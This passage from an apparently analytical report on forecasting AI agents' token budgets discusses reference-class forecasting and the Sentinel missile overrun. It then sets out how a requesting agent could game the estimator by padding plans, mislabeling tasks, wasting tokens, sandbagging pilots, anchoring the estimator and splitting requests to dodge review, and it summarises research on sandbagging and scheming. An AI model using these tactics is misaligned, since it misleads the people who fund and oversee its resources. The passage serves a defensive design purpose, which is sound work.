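|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 23.0 | 28.9 | 26% |
| Procurement | 47.9 | 57.7 | 20% |
| Military construction | 6.9 | 19.0 | 174% |
| Operations and maintenance | 0 | 0.9 | – |
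| Total | 77.7 | 106.4 | 37% |

Construction made up 9 percent of the baseline but 42 percent of the increase. Korda and Knight-Boyle explain that the Air Force had wrongly assumed it could refurbish the old silos and reuse their copper cabling. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Press Briefing Announcing Sentinel ICBM Nunn-McCurdy Decision* (2024) that in 2020 knowledge of the ground facilities had been "insufficient in hindsight to have a high-quality cost estimate".

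CAPE's independence helped little because both sides priced the same plan, as in the earlier aircraft example. Their estimates differed by much less than the old 10 percent threshold.

Allowances for risk did not help much either. The Air Force's program office included about $0.5 billion for uncertainty in construction, but construction costs then grew by $12 billion. The independent estimators added money for several risks, including software and the plan to design and build at the same time. Both estimates expected development to take two years longer than planned, and technical reviewers gave a similar warning about the software. These concerns were reasonable, but a range that reflects the known uncertainties will still be too narrow if a basic assumption is wrong. As late as December 2022, the department listed "no known risks" for the baseline.

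Nobody yet knows what Sentinel will cost. The 81 percent is the difference between two estimates, and the second was only a P50. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the Air Force now plans to build 450 new silos, and that more than a quarter of them may be on land it doesn't own. In February, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reported that a new decision on full development was due by the end of the year. New cost figures were still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported on December 5 that the decision was close.

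A request to an AI agent can also depend on an untested assumption. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a billing system to a new database. The job needs 2 million tokens if the existing tests still work and 6 million if the agent has to rewrite them. An estimator that gives the tests a 70 percent chance of working would forecast an average of 3.2 million, which is wrong in both cases. Reporting both figures and explaining that they depend on the tests would be more useful, especially if the agent can check whether the tests work for 100,000 tokens.

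### An unknown method

Some jobs have a clear goal but no known way to reach it. Alan Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem seems to suggest that nobody can estimate their cost. He showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

The proof starts by assuming that such a checker exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

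No estimator can give a correct upper limit on run time for every program that eventually stops. If one could, anyone could run a program for that long, see whether it was still going, and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but ordinary programs can still be predictable. The supercomputer schedulers described earlier made useful predictions for most of their jobs. The theorem also does not apply to a run with a cap of 3 million tokens, because such a run always stops. Running the agent will show whether it finishes within the cap, though there may be no way to find out that uses less compute.

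The theorem does limit estimates for some open-ended work, such as proving new mathematical results. Suppose a formula could give an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement. A program could then check every proof up to that length to determine whether any given statement was provable, which Turing also showed to be impossible. So no formula can give a reliable upper limit on the resources needed for every proof.

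In practice, the bigger problem is that nobody knows how likely each attempt is to succeed. Suppose an attempt uses 0.5 million tokens. In the first row of the table, each attempt at any job has a one-in-four chance of success. In the second, half the jobs are easy, with a one-in-two chance, and half are hard, with a one-in-twenty chance, but the estimator can't tell which are which.

| Tokens needed (millions) | P50 | P80 | P95 |
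|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs alike | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Easy and hard jobs mixed | 1.5 | 9.0 | 22.5 |

The P50 is the same, but the P95 is four times as high for the mixed jobs. Failures also raise the number of further attempts the agent should expect to need. A mixed job takes 11 attempts on average, but if the first five fail, the job is almost certainly a hard one, and the agent should expect to need about 19 more.

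### Why a few past cases mislead

Costs like those of the mixed jobs have a heavy tail, meaning a few cases cost many times more than the rest. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 5,392 information technology projects and found that their cost overruns followed a power law. Under a power law, each doubling in the size of an overrun makes it less likely by the same factor, so very large overruns are far more common than under a bell curve, where they almost never happen. They attribute this pattern to the way the parts of an IT system depend on one another, which allows a fault in one part to set off a chain of others.

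Cantarelli and colleagues give the average overrun from that study as 73 percent, but few projects come close to the average. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that 18 percent of IT projects overran by more than 50 percent, and that those overruns averaged 447 percent. For the overall average to be 73 percent, the other 82 percent must have averaged about 9 percent under budget.

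An estimator with only five past projects could therefore get very different averages by chance. The table assumes that every project in the tail overran by 447 percent and every other project came in 9 percent under budget.

| Tail projects among the five | Chance | Average overrun of the five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | −9% |
| One | 41% | 82% |
| Two or more | 22% | 173% or more |

A sample of five past IT projects would suggest, more than a third of the time, that such projects usually cost less than planned. Real samples vary even more because the largest overruns differ greatly in size.

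The median is steadier, since it would come from the tail in only about 4 percent of samples of five. But it leaves out the expensive projects, which cause most of the financial damage. A cap on each run protects a company better. If no run can use more than 2 million tokens, the average over many runs becomes much easier to predict, though the cap will prevent a few repairs.

### Is every task unique?

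A requester can call almost any task novel, because no two tasks are identical, but the differences matter only if they change the cost. The 20 past repairs each fixed a different bug, and their costs were still useful for forecasting the cost of the next one.

Cantarelli and colleagues describe uniqueness bias as the habit of dismissing past evidence because "our project is different", however similar the earlier projects were. In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested its effects on 219 projects and found that the more unique people thought a project was, the worse it did. That is a reason to distrust claims of uniqueness, but it does not prove the belief caused the poor results. Projects that really are unusual are probably harder to carry out, and they also look more unusual to the people running them.

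Cantarelli and colleagues report Jeffrey Pinto's objection that reference-class forecasting carries past overruns forward regardless of what caused them. The objection is strongest for a novel task, which may face problems that the past projects never had.

On balance, an estimator should treat a job as ordinary unless its own forecasting errors show otherwise. In TokenCast's tests, accuracy barely fell for longer repairs but fell a great deal in a new application area, a difference nobody could have established by debating which job was more unusual.

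The best comparisons for a novel task may be jobs that were novel in the same way, as with the chemical plant described earlier. Past projects that reused decades-old structures might have been a better guide for Sentinel's silos than past missile programs. For a coding agent, the best comparisons might be first repairs in unfamiliar codebases.

### What an estimator can do

An estimator can start by measuring how far the new job is from past jobs. It calculates the distance from each job, including the new one, to the 20th most similar past job, using the features it uses for forecasting. If the new job's distance is greater than that of 95 percent of past jobs, the estimator marks the new job as unfamiliar.

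Distance can detect new kinds of task, and the harness's records show directly when the model or harness is new. Distance is much less likely to reveal an immature specification or an unknown method, because the request may be worded like any other. Other signs may help in those cases. If several models write very different plans from the same description, the specification is probably incomplete. If the agent has failed at all the most similar jobs, perhaps nobody knows a method that works.

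The estimator can then widen its range. A company with ten kinds of job could work out how much to widen it by forecasting each kind from the other nine, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Suppose the company has to multiply its P80s by 2.5 for them to cover 80 percent of actual costs. For a new kind of job, the estimator would then raise a P80 of 2 million tokens to 5 million. The 2.5 is rough because it comes from only ten kinds of job. With the wider range, the grantor would no longer challenge a request for 3 million. That is reasonable when there is little evidence against the request, but it lets some padding through.

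When an estimate's range would be too wide, it is better to give no estimate, which machine-learning researchers call abstention. A P95 of 40 million tokens would make almost any request look acceptable, although it is that high only because the estimator knows too little about the job. Suppose an estimator has forecast 1,000 jobs. Of the 900 most familiar, 720 stayed within their P80, but only 40 of the other 100 did. If the estimator declines to forecast jobs like those 100, its P80 is correct for the rest, but somebody else has to review the unfamiliar requests. The company's records should determine which requests are unfamiliar, because an agent might gain from claiming that its job is new.

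The estimator may still be able to estimate the resources needed for the next step. Reading the relevant files or reproducing a crash probably takes about the same resources in many different jobs, even when the full repairs do not. This kind of exploration revealed Sentinel's cost growth. Andrew Hunter, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, said in 2024 that the department discovered the growth because it had brought forward the design of the ground facilities, and that it had not yet spent any of the extra money.

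When the method is unknown, the next step is one more attempt. In the example with easy and hard jobs, a grantor could approve attempts one at a time and stop after five, so that no job uses more than 2.5 million tokens. The agent would still solve 97 percent of the easy jobs and 23 percent of the hard ones.

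## How a requesting agent can manipulate the estimator's inputs

A requesting agent that supplies some of the information behind an estimate can distort it deliberately, whereas novelty makes an estimate unreliable even when nobody wants it to be wrong. Even an estimator that runs under its own account and answers to whoever pays may learn about the job from a description, a spending history and a to-do list that the agent wrote or influenced.

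No published experiment appears to have tested a requesting agent with a cost estimator. Nabi and colleagues ran what they believe is the first randomized, placebo-controlled test of how budgets affect coding agents. They varied whether a cap applied and whether the agent knew about it, but the agents never asked for a budget. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026), language models bid for shares of a fixed resource whose price rose with the total bid, but nobody estimated what each bidder needed. The evidence therefore comes from studies of related questions, such as whether a number in a prompt changes a model's estimate.

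The table lists eight exposed inputs. The token figures are based on the 20 past repairs (P50 of 1 million tokens, P80 of 2 million) and on simple assumptions explained under each heading. They indicate how far an estimate could move, but they don't measure how often agents try to move it.

| Input | Who produces it | How far the estimate could move |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | The user, or the agent when it delegates work | P80 from 2 to 5 million if the estimator accepts that the job is new |
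| Base estimate, in the ratio version | The agent | To any figure |
| Reference class | The estimator, using labels that the agent may supply | P80 from 1.2 to 4 million |
| Past costs | The harness, which records what the agent chose to do | P80 from 2 to at most 4 million |
| Pilot run | The agent | In proportion to what the agent uses |
| Progress signals | The agent, through its to-do list and actions | Unknown |
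| Text read by a language model | The agent, among others | P50 from 1 million to as much as 2.8 million |
| Number of requests | The agent | Combined P80s from 2 to 6 million for three requests |

### The task description

An agent has little influence over a bug report that a person writes. But it writes the estimator's input itself when it divides a job among other agents, turns a vague instruction into a specification, or explains why it needs more tokens.

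An agent could raise the estimate by adding scope. If a login page needs one corrected line but the agent describes the job as reworking the login module, the estimator may give an accurate estimate for the larger job. Leaving work out lowers the estimate. In the earlier billing example, a description that doesn't mention rewriting the tests would probably get an estimate of 2 million tokens instead of 6 million. Budzier similarly blames High Speed 2's low starting estimate on long lists of exclusions.

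The agent could also describe the job as unlike anything in the records. The earlier allowance for unfamiliar work would then raise the P80 from 2 million to 5 million. An estimator that declines to forecast such work would provide no check.

TokenCast also depends on the description. Ouyang and colleagues found that the length of the first request is the most important feature before a run starts, with a relative importance of 0.24. This figure measures how much the predictor relies on that length, not how many tokens a longer description would add to the forecast. The tasks came from public benchmarks, so the agents had no part in writing them.

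### The base estimate

The ratio version of reference-class forecasting multiplies the requester's own figure, so the requester can reach any final figure it likes. With a known uplift of 50 percent:

final estimate = 1.5 × reported base

reported base = desired final estimate ÷ 1.5

Suppose an agent expects a repair to take 1 million tokens. If it reports that figure, the final estimate is 1.5 million. To get 3 million, it can report 2 million. An agent can also buy in by reporting too little. If it expects to need 3 million but thinks the grantor will refuse anything above 1.5 million, it can report 1 million.

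Keeping the uplift secret helps only until the agent sees one final estimate, because it can divide that estimate by its own figure to find the uplift. Recalculating the uplift from newer records doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent reports 4 million, receives 6 million and spends all of it, the recalculated uplift is still 50 percent. If the agent habitually reports 1 million for jobs that take 3 million, the uplift will eventually rise to 200 percent, and the agent can then report 500,000.

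People who plan public works have the same opportunity. Park cites a 2016 warning by Jenner that planners may become more optimistic because they know someone will adjust their forecasts. The small average overrun in Park's study suggests that British planners didn't offset the uplift completely, although a few sponsors could have done so without it showing in the average.

Park also quotes Merrow, who explains that deliberate misstatement is less common in private projects because no taxpayer will pay for the overrun later. In this respect, an AI agent is closer to a public sponsor than to a private investor, because somebody else pays for its tokens.

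### The reference class

The estimator usually chooses the reference class, but it bases that choice on labels and descriptions. Of the 20 past repairs, the 12 for display bugs have a P80 of 1.2 million tokens, and the eight for crashes have a P80 of 4 million. Labeling a display bug as a crash therefore more than triples the P80.

Such a label can be plausible. If a page goes blank because the program behind it stopped, both labels are reasonable, but an agent that has read the code knows which one better describes the work. TokenCast also takes a difficulty label as input, which a company's bug reports may lack unless the agent supplies it.

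Forecasters make similar judgments about public projects. In the procedure Park describes, they treat a project as non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique or highly complex, and they adjust its estimate accordingly. The sponsor usually knows more than anyone else about these three qualities and may care which adjustment applies.

### Past costs

The harness records the resources each run uses, so an agent without access to the records can't change them afterwards. But the agent decides how much to use during each run, and that usage later becomes evidence of what similar jobs need.

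If the agent had doubled its spending on five of the 20 repairs, the effect on the P80, which is the 16th-lowest cost, would depend on which five.

| Runs with doubled spending | P80 (millions of tokens) | Extra tokens spent (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 |
| The five cheapest | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Five at random | 2.4 (median) | 8.0 (average) |
| The five most expensive | 4.0 | 18.8 |

Doubling the token counts of the five smallest runs does not change the P80, because all five stay below it. Doubling five runs chosen at random raises the P80 about 87 percent of the time, and the median resulting P80 is 2.4 million tokens. Doubling any five runs can raise the P80 to at most 4 million tokens, and at that level the request for 3 million tokens would fall from P90 to P75.

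An agent would need an unusual motive to manipulate the inputs this way deliberately. It would waste tokens in one run to get a larger budget in another, possibly months later and for a different user. An agent that pursues only its current task gains nothing from that.

Faulty software can inflate the records even when no agent is trying to manipulate them. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. In a typical failure, the software keeps retrying an action that costs a few cents until the bill reaches thousands of dollars. Khan looked specifically for overruns, so the collection doesn't show how common they are.

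One runaway job affects the average much more than the percentiles. If the largest of the 20 repairs had used 75 million tokens instead of 7.5 million, the P80 and even the P95 would not change, but the average would rise from 1.6 million to about 5 million. A company that multiplies its average token use by the number of jobs it expects would budget about three times as many tokens as it needs.

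### Behavior in a pilot run

A company that runs a new model on 20 old jobs to update its estimates lets that model influence its own future budgets. If the new model in the earlier example had used twice as many tokens as it needed, the estimator would have multiplied the older records by 1.4 instead of 0.7. A P80 of 2 million tokens would have become 2.8 million instead of 1.4 million, and every other estimate based on those records would also have been twice as high as it should have been.

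Sandbagging is deliberately performing badly on a test. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarizes two earlier studies of it. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their general performance. Meinke and colleagues found that some models underperformed strategically as part of wider scheming that nobody had told them to do.

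Small models seem to be worse at deliberately underperforming. In the 2026 paper's pilot, researchers told small models to underperform on multiple-choice questions, but the models didn't score significantly below chance in any of the 12 combinations tested. Llama-3-8B mostly followed the instruction by favoring certain answer positions, choosing option E or F 58 percent of the time.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that hints about a test's consequences could lead models to underperform without being specially trained to do so. The exception was writing code, where models stated in their reasoning that they intended to do badly but still produced correct programs. The paper suggests that the need for valid, working code protects against sandbagging.

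That protection probably wouldn't extend to cost. A correct repair can take 20 calls or 60, and the tests will pass either way. These experiments all measured wrong answers, so they show that some models can adjust their performance to a test's consequences, but not that the models would waste tokens in a pilot. The closest result on resources comes from the AgentTime experiments, in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes appeared to finish its work and then wait until the suggested time ran out.

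### Progress signals

Updating an estimate during a run requires evidence of how much work remains, and much of that evidence comes from the agent. Ouyang and colleagues found that, after a call finishes, three features are about equally important to TokenCast.

| Feature | Relative importance | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens in the last call | 0.28 | What the agent has read and kept in its history |
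| Remaining items in the plan | 0.25 | The agent's to-do list |
| Calls without progress | 0.23 | The agent's recent actions |

The provider counts the input tokens, so the agent can't misreport them, but it can raise the count by opening more files. It has even more control over the to-do list. Suppose a simpler estimator allowed 100,000 tokens for each remaining item. A five-item plan would get 500,000 tokens, but if the agent split every item in two, it would get 1 million for the same work.

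TokenCast counts a call as progress if the agent edits a file, runs a test, finishes an item in its plan or updates the to-do list. These signs are sensible when the agent has no reason to fake them, but none proves that the repair is closer to working.

An agent would gain from appearing to have a lot left to do if it wants a larger budget, and from appearing almost finished if it wants to avoid being stopped. Ouyang and colleagues trained and tested TokenCast on runs in which its forecasts had no effect on the agents. A plan's length may become a weaker predictor of its cost once longer plans bring larger budgets, but nobody has measured by how much.

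### Numbers in the text

A language model that estimates costs may see the amount an agent requests before it gives its own figure. Psychologists call the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate "anchoring". In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

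An anchoring index measures how strongly an anchor pulls estimates toward it. At 0 the anchor has no effect, and at 1 estimates move as far as the anchor does. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for factual quantities after showing them numbers 50 percent above the truth or a third below it. The prompt described the numbers as output from an unrelated random-number generator. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had an index of 0.04. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95.

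Anchors seem to affect a model much less when it knows the answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120b on general-knowledge questions and on invented quantities, such as facts about commodities that do not exist. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for general knowledge, where the model ignored anchors almost completely, and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities, where it copied them. The usual figure for people is about 0.49.

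Bose points out that copying the anchor may be rational when the prompt contains no other information. An estimator with no similar records would be in much the same position, and giving weight to the agent's figure might make its forecast more accurate. But the forecast would no longer be independent, and the grantor might take the agreement between the two figures as confirmation.

A model's confidence may protect it from anchoring more than its accuracy does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if they were wrong, and remained susceptible when they were unsure, even if they were accurate.

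The indices in Jhang's study give a rough idea of the possible effect on a cost estimate. Suppose a model would estimate 1 million tokens by itself, but the agent's request mentions 3 million. On the logarithmic scale that Jhang uses, if the request pulls the estimate as strongly as the study's anchors did:

anchored estimate = own estimate × (stated figure ÷ own estimate)^index

An index of 0.04 gives about 1.04 million tokens, and an index of 0.95 gives about 2.8 million. Asking Qwen3-8B for five weighted estimates instead of one cut its index to 0.34, which would give about 1.5 million. The same change raised gpt-oss-120b's index from 0.04 to 0.20, so a change that helps one model can make another worse.

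Anchors also affect models that judge finished work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt called the text a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Across about 185,000 valid answers, seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included this information.

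The effect varied widely across models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B's score hardly changed. Closer tests on a few combinations of model and task suggested that the presence of a low score mattered more than its exact value. Neither asking the model to reason step by step nor warning it to disregard the earlier information reduced the effect on scores.

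*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) suggests that a grantor can't reliably spot anchoring by reading the estimator's explanation. When researchers gave a model a suggested score for a piece of research, the reasons in its review often changed along with the score, especially when the suggestion was higher than the model's own first score. An anchored cost estimate could likewise come with a plausible explanation of why the repair needs 3 million tokens.

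### Claims in the text

False statements about the work can also mislead a model. *Gaming the Judge (2026)* tested this on 800 recorded runs of agents using websites. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning but kept every action and screenshot the same, then had other models judge whether each run had succeeded. Invented claims of progress made GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to judge a failed run successful. A more confident style, with no new claims, made them 5 to 10 points more likely to do so.

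Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress on its judgments from 27 points to 18. Models that were better at interpreting screenshots were harder to mislead. All the models tested as judges are now old. An estimator that reads an agent's notes to predict the remaining work can make the same kind of error.

Giving the judge tools to check for itself doesn't fully solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the full record of an agent's run and tools to inspect the results, then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Across five sets of tasks, the note reversed up to 40 percent of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. Even an offhand remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one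 in ten.

In 67 to 75 percent of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges checked the evidence, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. They also reversed more often in runs where they had investigated longer, perhaps because those cases were harder.

A requesting agent would probably have less influence than Brown and colleagues' expert. The note had about half the effect when it appeared in the middle of the agent's run, where most of an agent's own text would be. It also had less effect when the researchers attributed it to an earlier language-model judge. Verdicts on software repairs, which executable tests can check, changed less often than verdicts on tasks involving files. But no equivalent test can check a cost forecast at the time of the request.

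The strongest contrary evidence comes from accounting. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) asked nine current models to estimate account balances for an auditor, then had someone dispute the estimate without offering new evidence. In one of the six cases, the client had set aside $850,000 for unpaid debts, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. The documents supported only half of the client's explanation for the gap, so the right estimate was $1.4 million.

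No model yielded significantly when the client's chief financial officer asked for a lower figure. When the officer also hinted at a job for the auditor, nearly all the models referred the matter to someone more senior. Two open models lowered their estimates when the partner in charge of the audit asked. Some models also moved toward a higher, more cautious figure, mostly when the partner or a colleague asked. An agent might therefore do better by presenting a large budget as prudent than by arguing with the estimate, although Wang did not test this.

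These results conflict less than they seem to. The documents given to Wang's models supported a definite figure, the models committed to an estimate before anyone challenged it, and the client's interest in the answer was apparent. An estimator that has few records of similar work and reads the agent's request first has none of these advantages.

Cost makes this harder, because a company can afford only a cheap model for most requests. The results for Qwen3-8B suggest that small models are more easily anchored, but Kapetanovic and colleagues found almost no effect on a model of the same size. Brown and colleagues found no clear link between a judge's ability and its resistance to the note. A company would have to test its chosen model on the kinds of estimates the model will make.

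### Splitting one request into several

Many systems review only large requests, so an agent may be able to avoid review by splitting a large request into smaller ones. Suppose a company reviews requests above 1 million tokens. An agent that needs 3 million could make three requests for 1 million each, and none would be reviewed. Britain's £5 million threshold for reference-class forecasts of transport projects creates a similar incentive for a sponsor who could divide one scheme into several.

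Splitting a job into several requests can weaken the estimate even if the company reviews every request. If an agent splits a repair with a P80 of 2 million into three parts, an estimator that compares each part with whole past repairs gives each one a P80 of 2 million. The three parts together could then receive 6 million without any of them exceeding its P80.

An agent can also have a good reason to split a job. The earlier run of 30 calls used 1.17 million input tokens, but three runs of ten calls would use only 570,000 if none had to reread what the others had found. A rule against splitting would therefore make some jobs use more tokens. The experiments on anchoring and judges did not test splitting, since none of them let an agent choose how many requests to make.

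### Manipulation and drift

All of these inputs can become distorted without any attempt to deceive. Suppose a developer trains an agent to fix bugs and rewards it for every successful repair. An estimator reads the agent's plan before each run and gives more tokens to runs whose plans happen to list more steps. If the extra tokens led to more successful repairs, as lifting a tight cap did in tests by Nabi and colleagues, longer plans would earn more reward, and training would make them more common. The agent could learn to pad its plans without ever reasoning about the estimator.

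Larger budgets can also raise spending directly. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave three models 72 questions that they could answer with cheap evidence, under budgets of 90, 240 and 480 cost units. GPT-5.4's average spending rose from 34 to 62 and then 90 units. Average spending by a version of Gemini rose from 116 to 248 units, partly because the model bought expensive research that the questions did not require. The larger budgets did not lead the models to choose better actions.

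Basing estimates on past spending can create a loop in which the estimate raises the budget, the budget raises spending, and the spending raises the next estimate. Doubling GPT-5.4's budget from 240 to 480 units raised its spending by 45 percent. Suppose a coding agent's spending rises with the square root of its budget, so each doubling of the budget raises spending by a similar 41 percent. A company sets each budget at a fixed multiple of the agent's recent spending, then raises that multiple by 20 percent. Spending first rises by about 10 percent, which increases the next budget and raises spending again. Eventually budgets settle 44 percent higher and spending 20 percent higher, although the jobs haven't changed.

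The records alone may not show whether an agent is manipulating the estimator or has drifted into writing longer plans. How its behavior changes with the incentive is a better clue. An agent that lengthens its plans deliberately should stop when it believes that nobody will use them to set a budget, while one that has drifted would probably continue. The first pattern fits the earlier experiment in which a model inflated its reported confidence when that helped its answer get selected.

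As with public works, whether an agent lengthens its plans on purpose affects how long a correction will last. If training has led an agent to list twice as many steps as before, the estimator can learn to allow half as many tokens for each, and the correction should last until the agent changes again. But an agent that lengthens its plans on purpose can respond to the correction by lengthening them further.

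## Protecting the estimator's inputs

A company can protect its estimates by leaving out information that the requesting agent could distort, limiting its weight, or checking it afterwards. Each option has a drawback, usually lower accuracy, because the agent that could distort the estimate also knows the most about the job.

### Ranking inputs by who controls them

| Rank | Inputs | Who controls them | Remaining weakness |
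|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's task statement, and usage records kept by the provider and the harness | The user and the company | The agent can raise a count by using more tokens |
| 2 | Past runs by other agents | Agents with no stake in this request | They may share the requester's model or habits |
| 3 | The requester's plan, labels, to-do list and explanation | The requester | It can change them at almost no cost |

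The requester's own past runs are harder to place, because they are metered but reflect its own choices.

An accurate record can still be easy to manipulate. Ouyang and colleagues' TokenCast counts a test as progress and labels any command that mentions a test directory as a test. The harness records the command correctly, but an agent could make almost any command count as progress by adding the name of a test directory. A company should therefore rank each input by how easy it is to change.

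No published test appears to show how much accuracy an estimator loses when it drops only the inputs that the agent writes. Ouyang and colleagues' results for software repairs suggest an upper limit on that loss. They compared TokenCast with predicting the median of past runs, which ignores the details of the job and the agent's progress. The median's average errors were 9 to 48 percent higher than TokenCast's for predictions made before the run, depending on the model, and 43 to 117 percent higher for predictions made after calls had finished. An estimator that kept the task statement and the token counts should lose less accuracy than that. Ignoring the agent's account probably reduces accuracy only a little for a first estimate, but may reduce it a lot for later ones.

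### Why useful inputs lose their value

Computer scientists study this trade-off as "strategic classification". A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into groups, such as accepted and rejected. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

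The model is a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, which may then change its input at a cost. The Jury wants the rule to classify the original input correctly. The Contestant receives 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so if its original input would be rejected, it will change it whenever it can gain acceptance at a cost of less than 2.

Suppose a company gives each repair either 1 million or 3 million tokens, and 50 of 100 repairs need the larger amount. The company can judge which repairs need it by the length of the agent's plan or by the metered token use of similar past repairs.

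| Input used | Correct budgets before agents react | Correct budgets after every agent writes a long plan |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the plan | 90 | 50 |
| Costs of similar past repairs | 75 | 75 |

Plan length was the better predictor until agents had a reason to write longer plans. Once every plan is long, every repair gets 3 million tokens, which is the right amount for only half of them. An estimator that learned from the earlier data to rely on plan length would then do worse than one that had never used it.

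The plan is still somewhat useful if changing it lowers the agent's payoff. Suppose each added step lowers the payoff by 0.5, repairs that need the larger budget have at least 10 steps, and other repairs have at most 9. An agent will add up to three steps, because a fourth would bring the total loss to 2. The company can therefore require 13 steps, which only agents with large repairs will reach. This rule always gives the right result, but an agent with an honest 10-step plan has to pad it to get the budget it needs. No threshold works if agents can add steps without lowering their payoff.

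Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient method can find a nearly optimal rule for costs of this kind. For more general costs, even coming close to the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case.

A company can also keep an easily faked input and check some of the answers. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, express the effect of checking as a price:

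price of faking = cost of faking + chance of detection × loss if caught

In one example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport some assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught instead of accepted costs the applicant a further 2. If the lender detects 5 percent of false reports, misreporting has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant misreports. If the lender detects 40 percent, the expected cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential instead. The lender can then use the asset report again, although it is as easy to fake as before.

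### Fixing the estimate before anyone opens the request

The easiest protection against anchoring is to make the estimate before the estimator sees the agent's request. The estimator works from the task statement and past records, and a separate program stores its figure in a log that neither the estimator nor the agent can edit. The program releases the request to the estimator only after storing the figure. It must also hide the estimate from the agent until the agent has submitted its request, or the agent could ask for exactly that amount.

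Making the first estimate without the agent's explanation adds almost no token use, but that estimate misses whatever the agent has found in the repository. The company can recover some of that information by letting the estimator read the explanation and make a second estimate, while keeping the first. If the estimate rises from 1 million to 1.6 million tokens, the grantor knows that 600,000 tokens depend on the agent's explanation and can have a program check the statements used to justify them.

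Letting the two models discuss their figures first would make their agreement much less informative. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had teams of identical models estimate quantities that people can only guess roughly. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93 percent, but reduced the error common to all of a model's answers to a question by less than 1 percent.

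The order of events is harder to preserve during a run, because the history already contains the agent's first request when the agent asks for more. The harness would have to remove the earlier figure, and any text that repeats it, before passing the history to the estimator. Giving the estimator only the token counts and test results is safer.

### Limiting the weight of the requester's own runs

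Excluding the requester's past runs from the reference class stops the requester from raising its future budgets by wasting tokens now, but makes the estimate less accurate. In the earlier tests on new models by Ouyang and colleagues, the error for the next call was about 7 percent higher when the estimator had no tasks from the model than when it had 20. The loss of accuracy is probably larger for whole jobs, because an estimate for a single call can use the length of the request, which is already known when the call starts.

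If the other agents are frugal, excluding the requester's past runs also moves the estimate toward a should-cost figure, which is what the task would take if done efficiently. A wasteful agent's request will then look padded even if it honestly states what the agent expects to use.

A cap on the requester's weight is a compromise. Suppose the 20 past repairs came from other agents, and the requester's own runs receive a share w of the total weight. The most it can do to raise the P80 is to make all its runs more expensive than everyone else's. The P80 then moves to a higher percentile of the other agents' runs:

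percentile of the others' runs = 80 ÷ (1 − w)

| Requester's share of the weight | Highest P80 it can cause (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 7.5 |
| More than 20% | As high as its own runs |

An agent with more than 20 percent of the weight can set the P80 by itself, and it needs only a little over 5 percent to set the P95. Lowering the estimate is harder. Very low-cost runs with 20 percent of the weight would lower the P80 only from 2 million to 1.8 million, because the costs below the P80 are closer together.

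The cap should apply to all agents that run on the same model, since they may have drifted in the same direction. A company that uses one model for everything has no independent runs and would have to pay for some.

### Repeating some jobs with another agent

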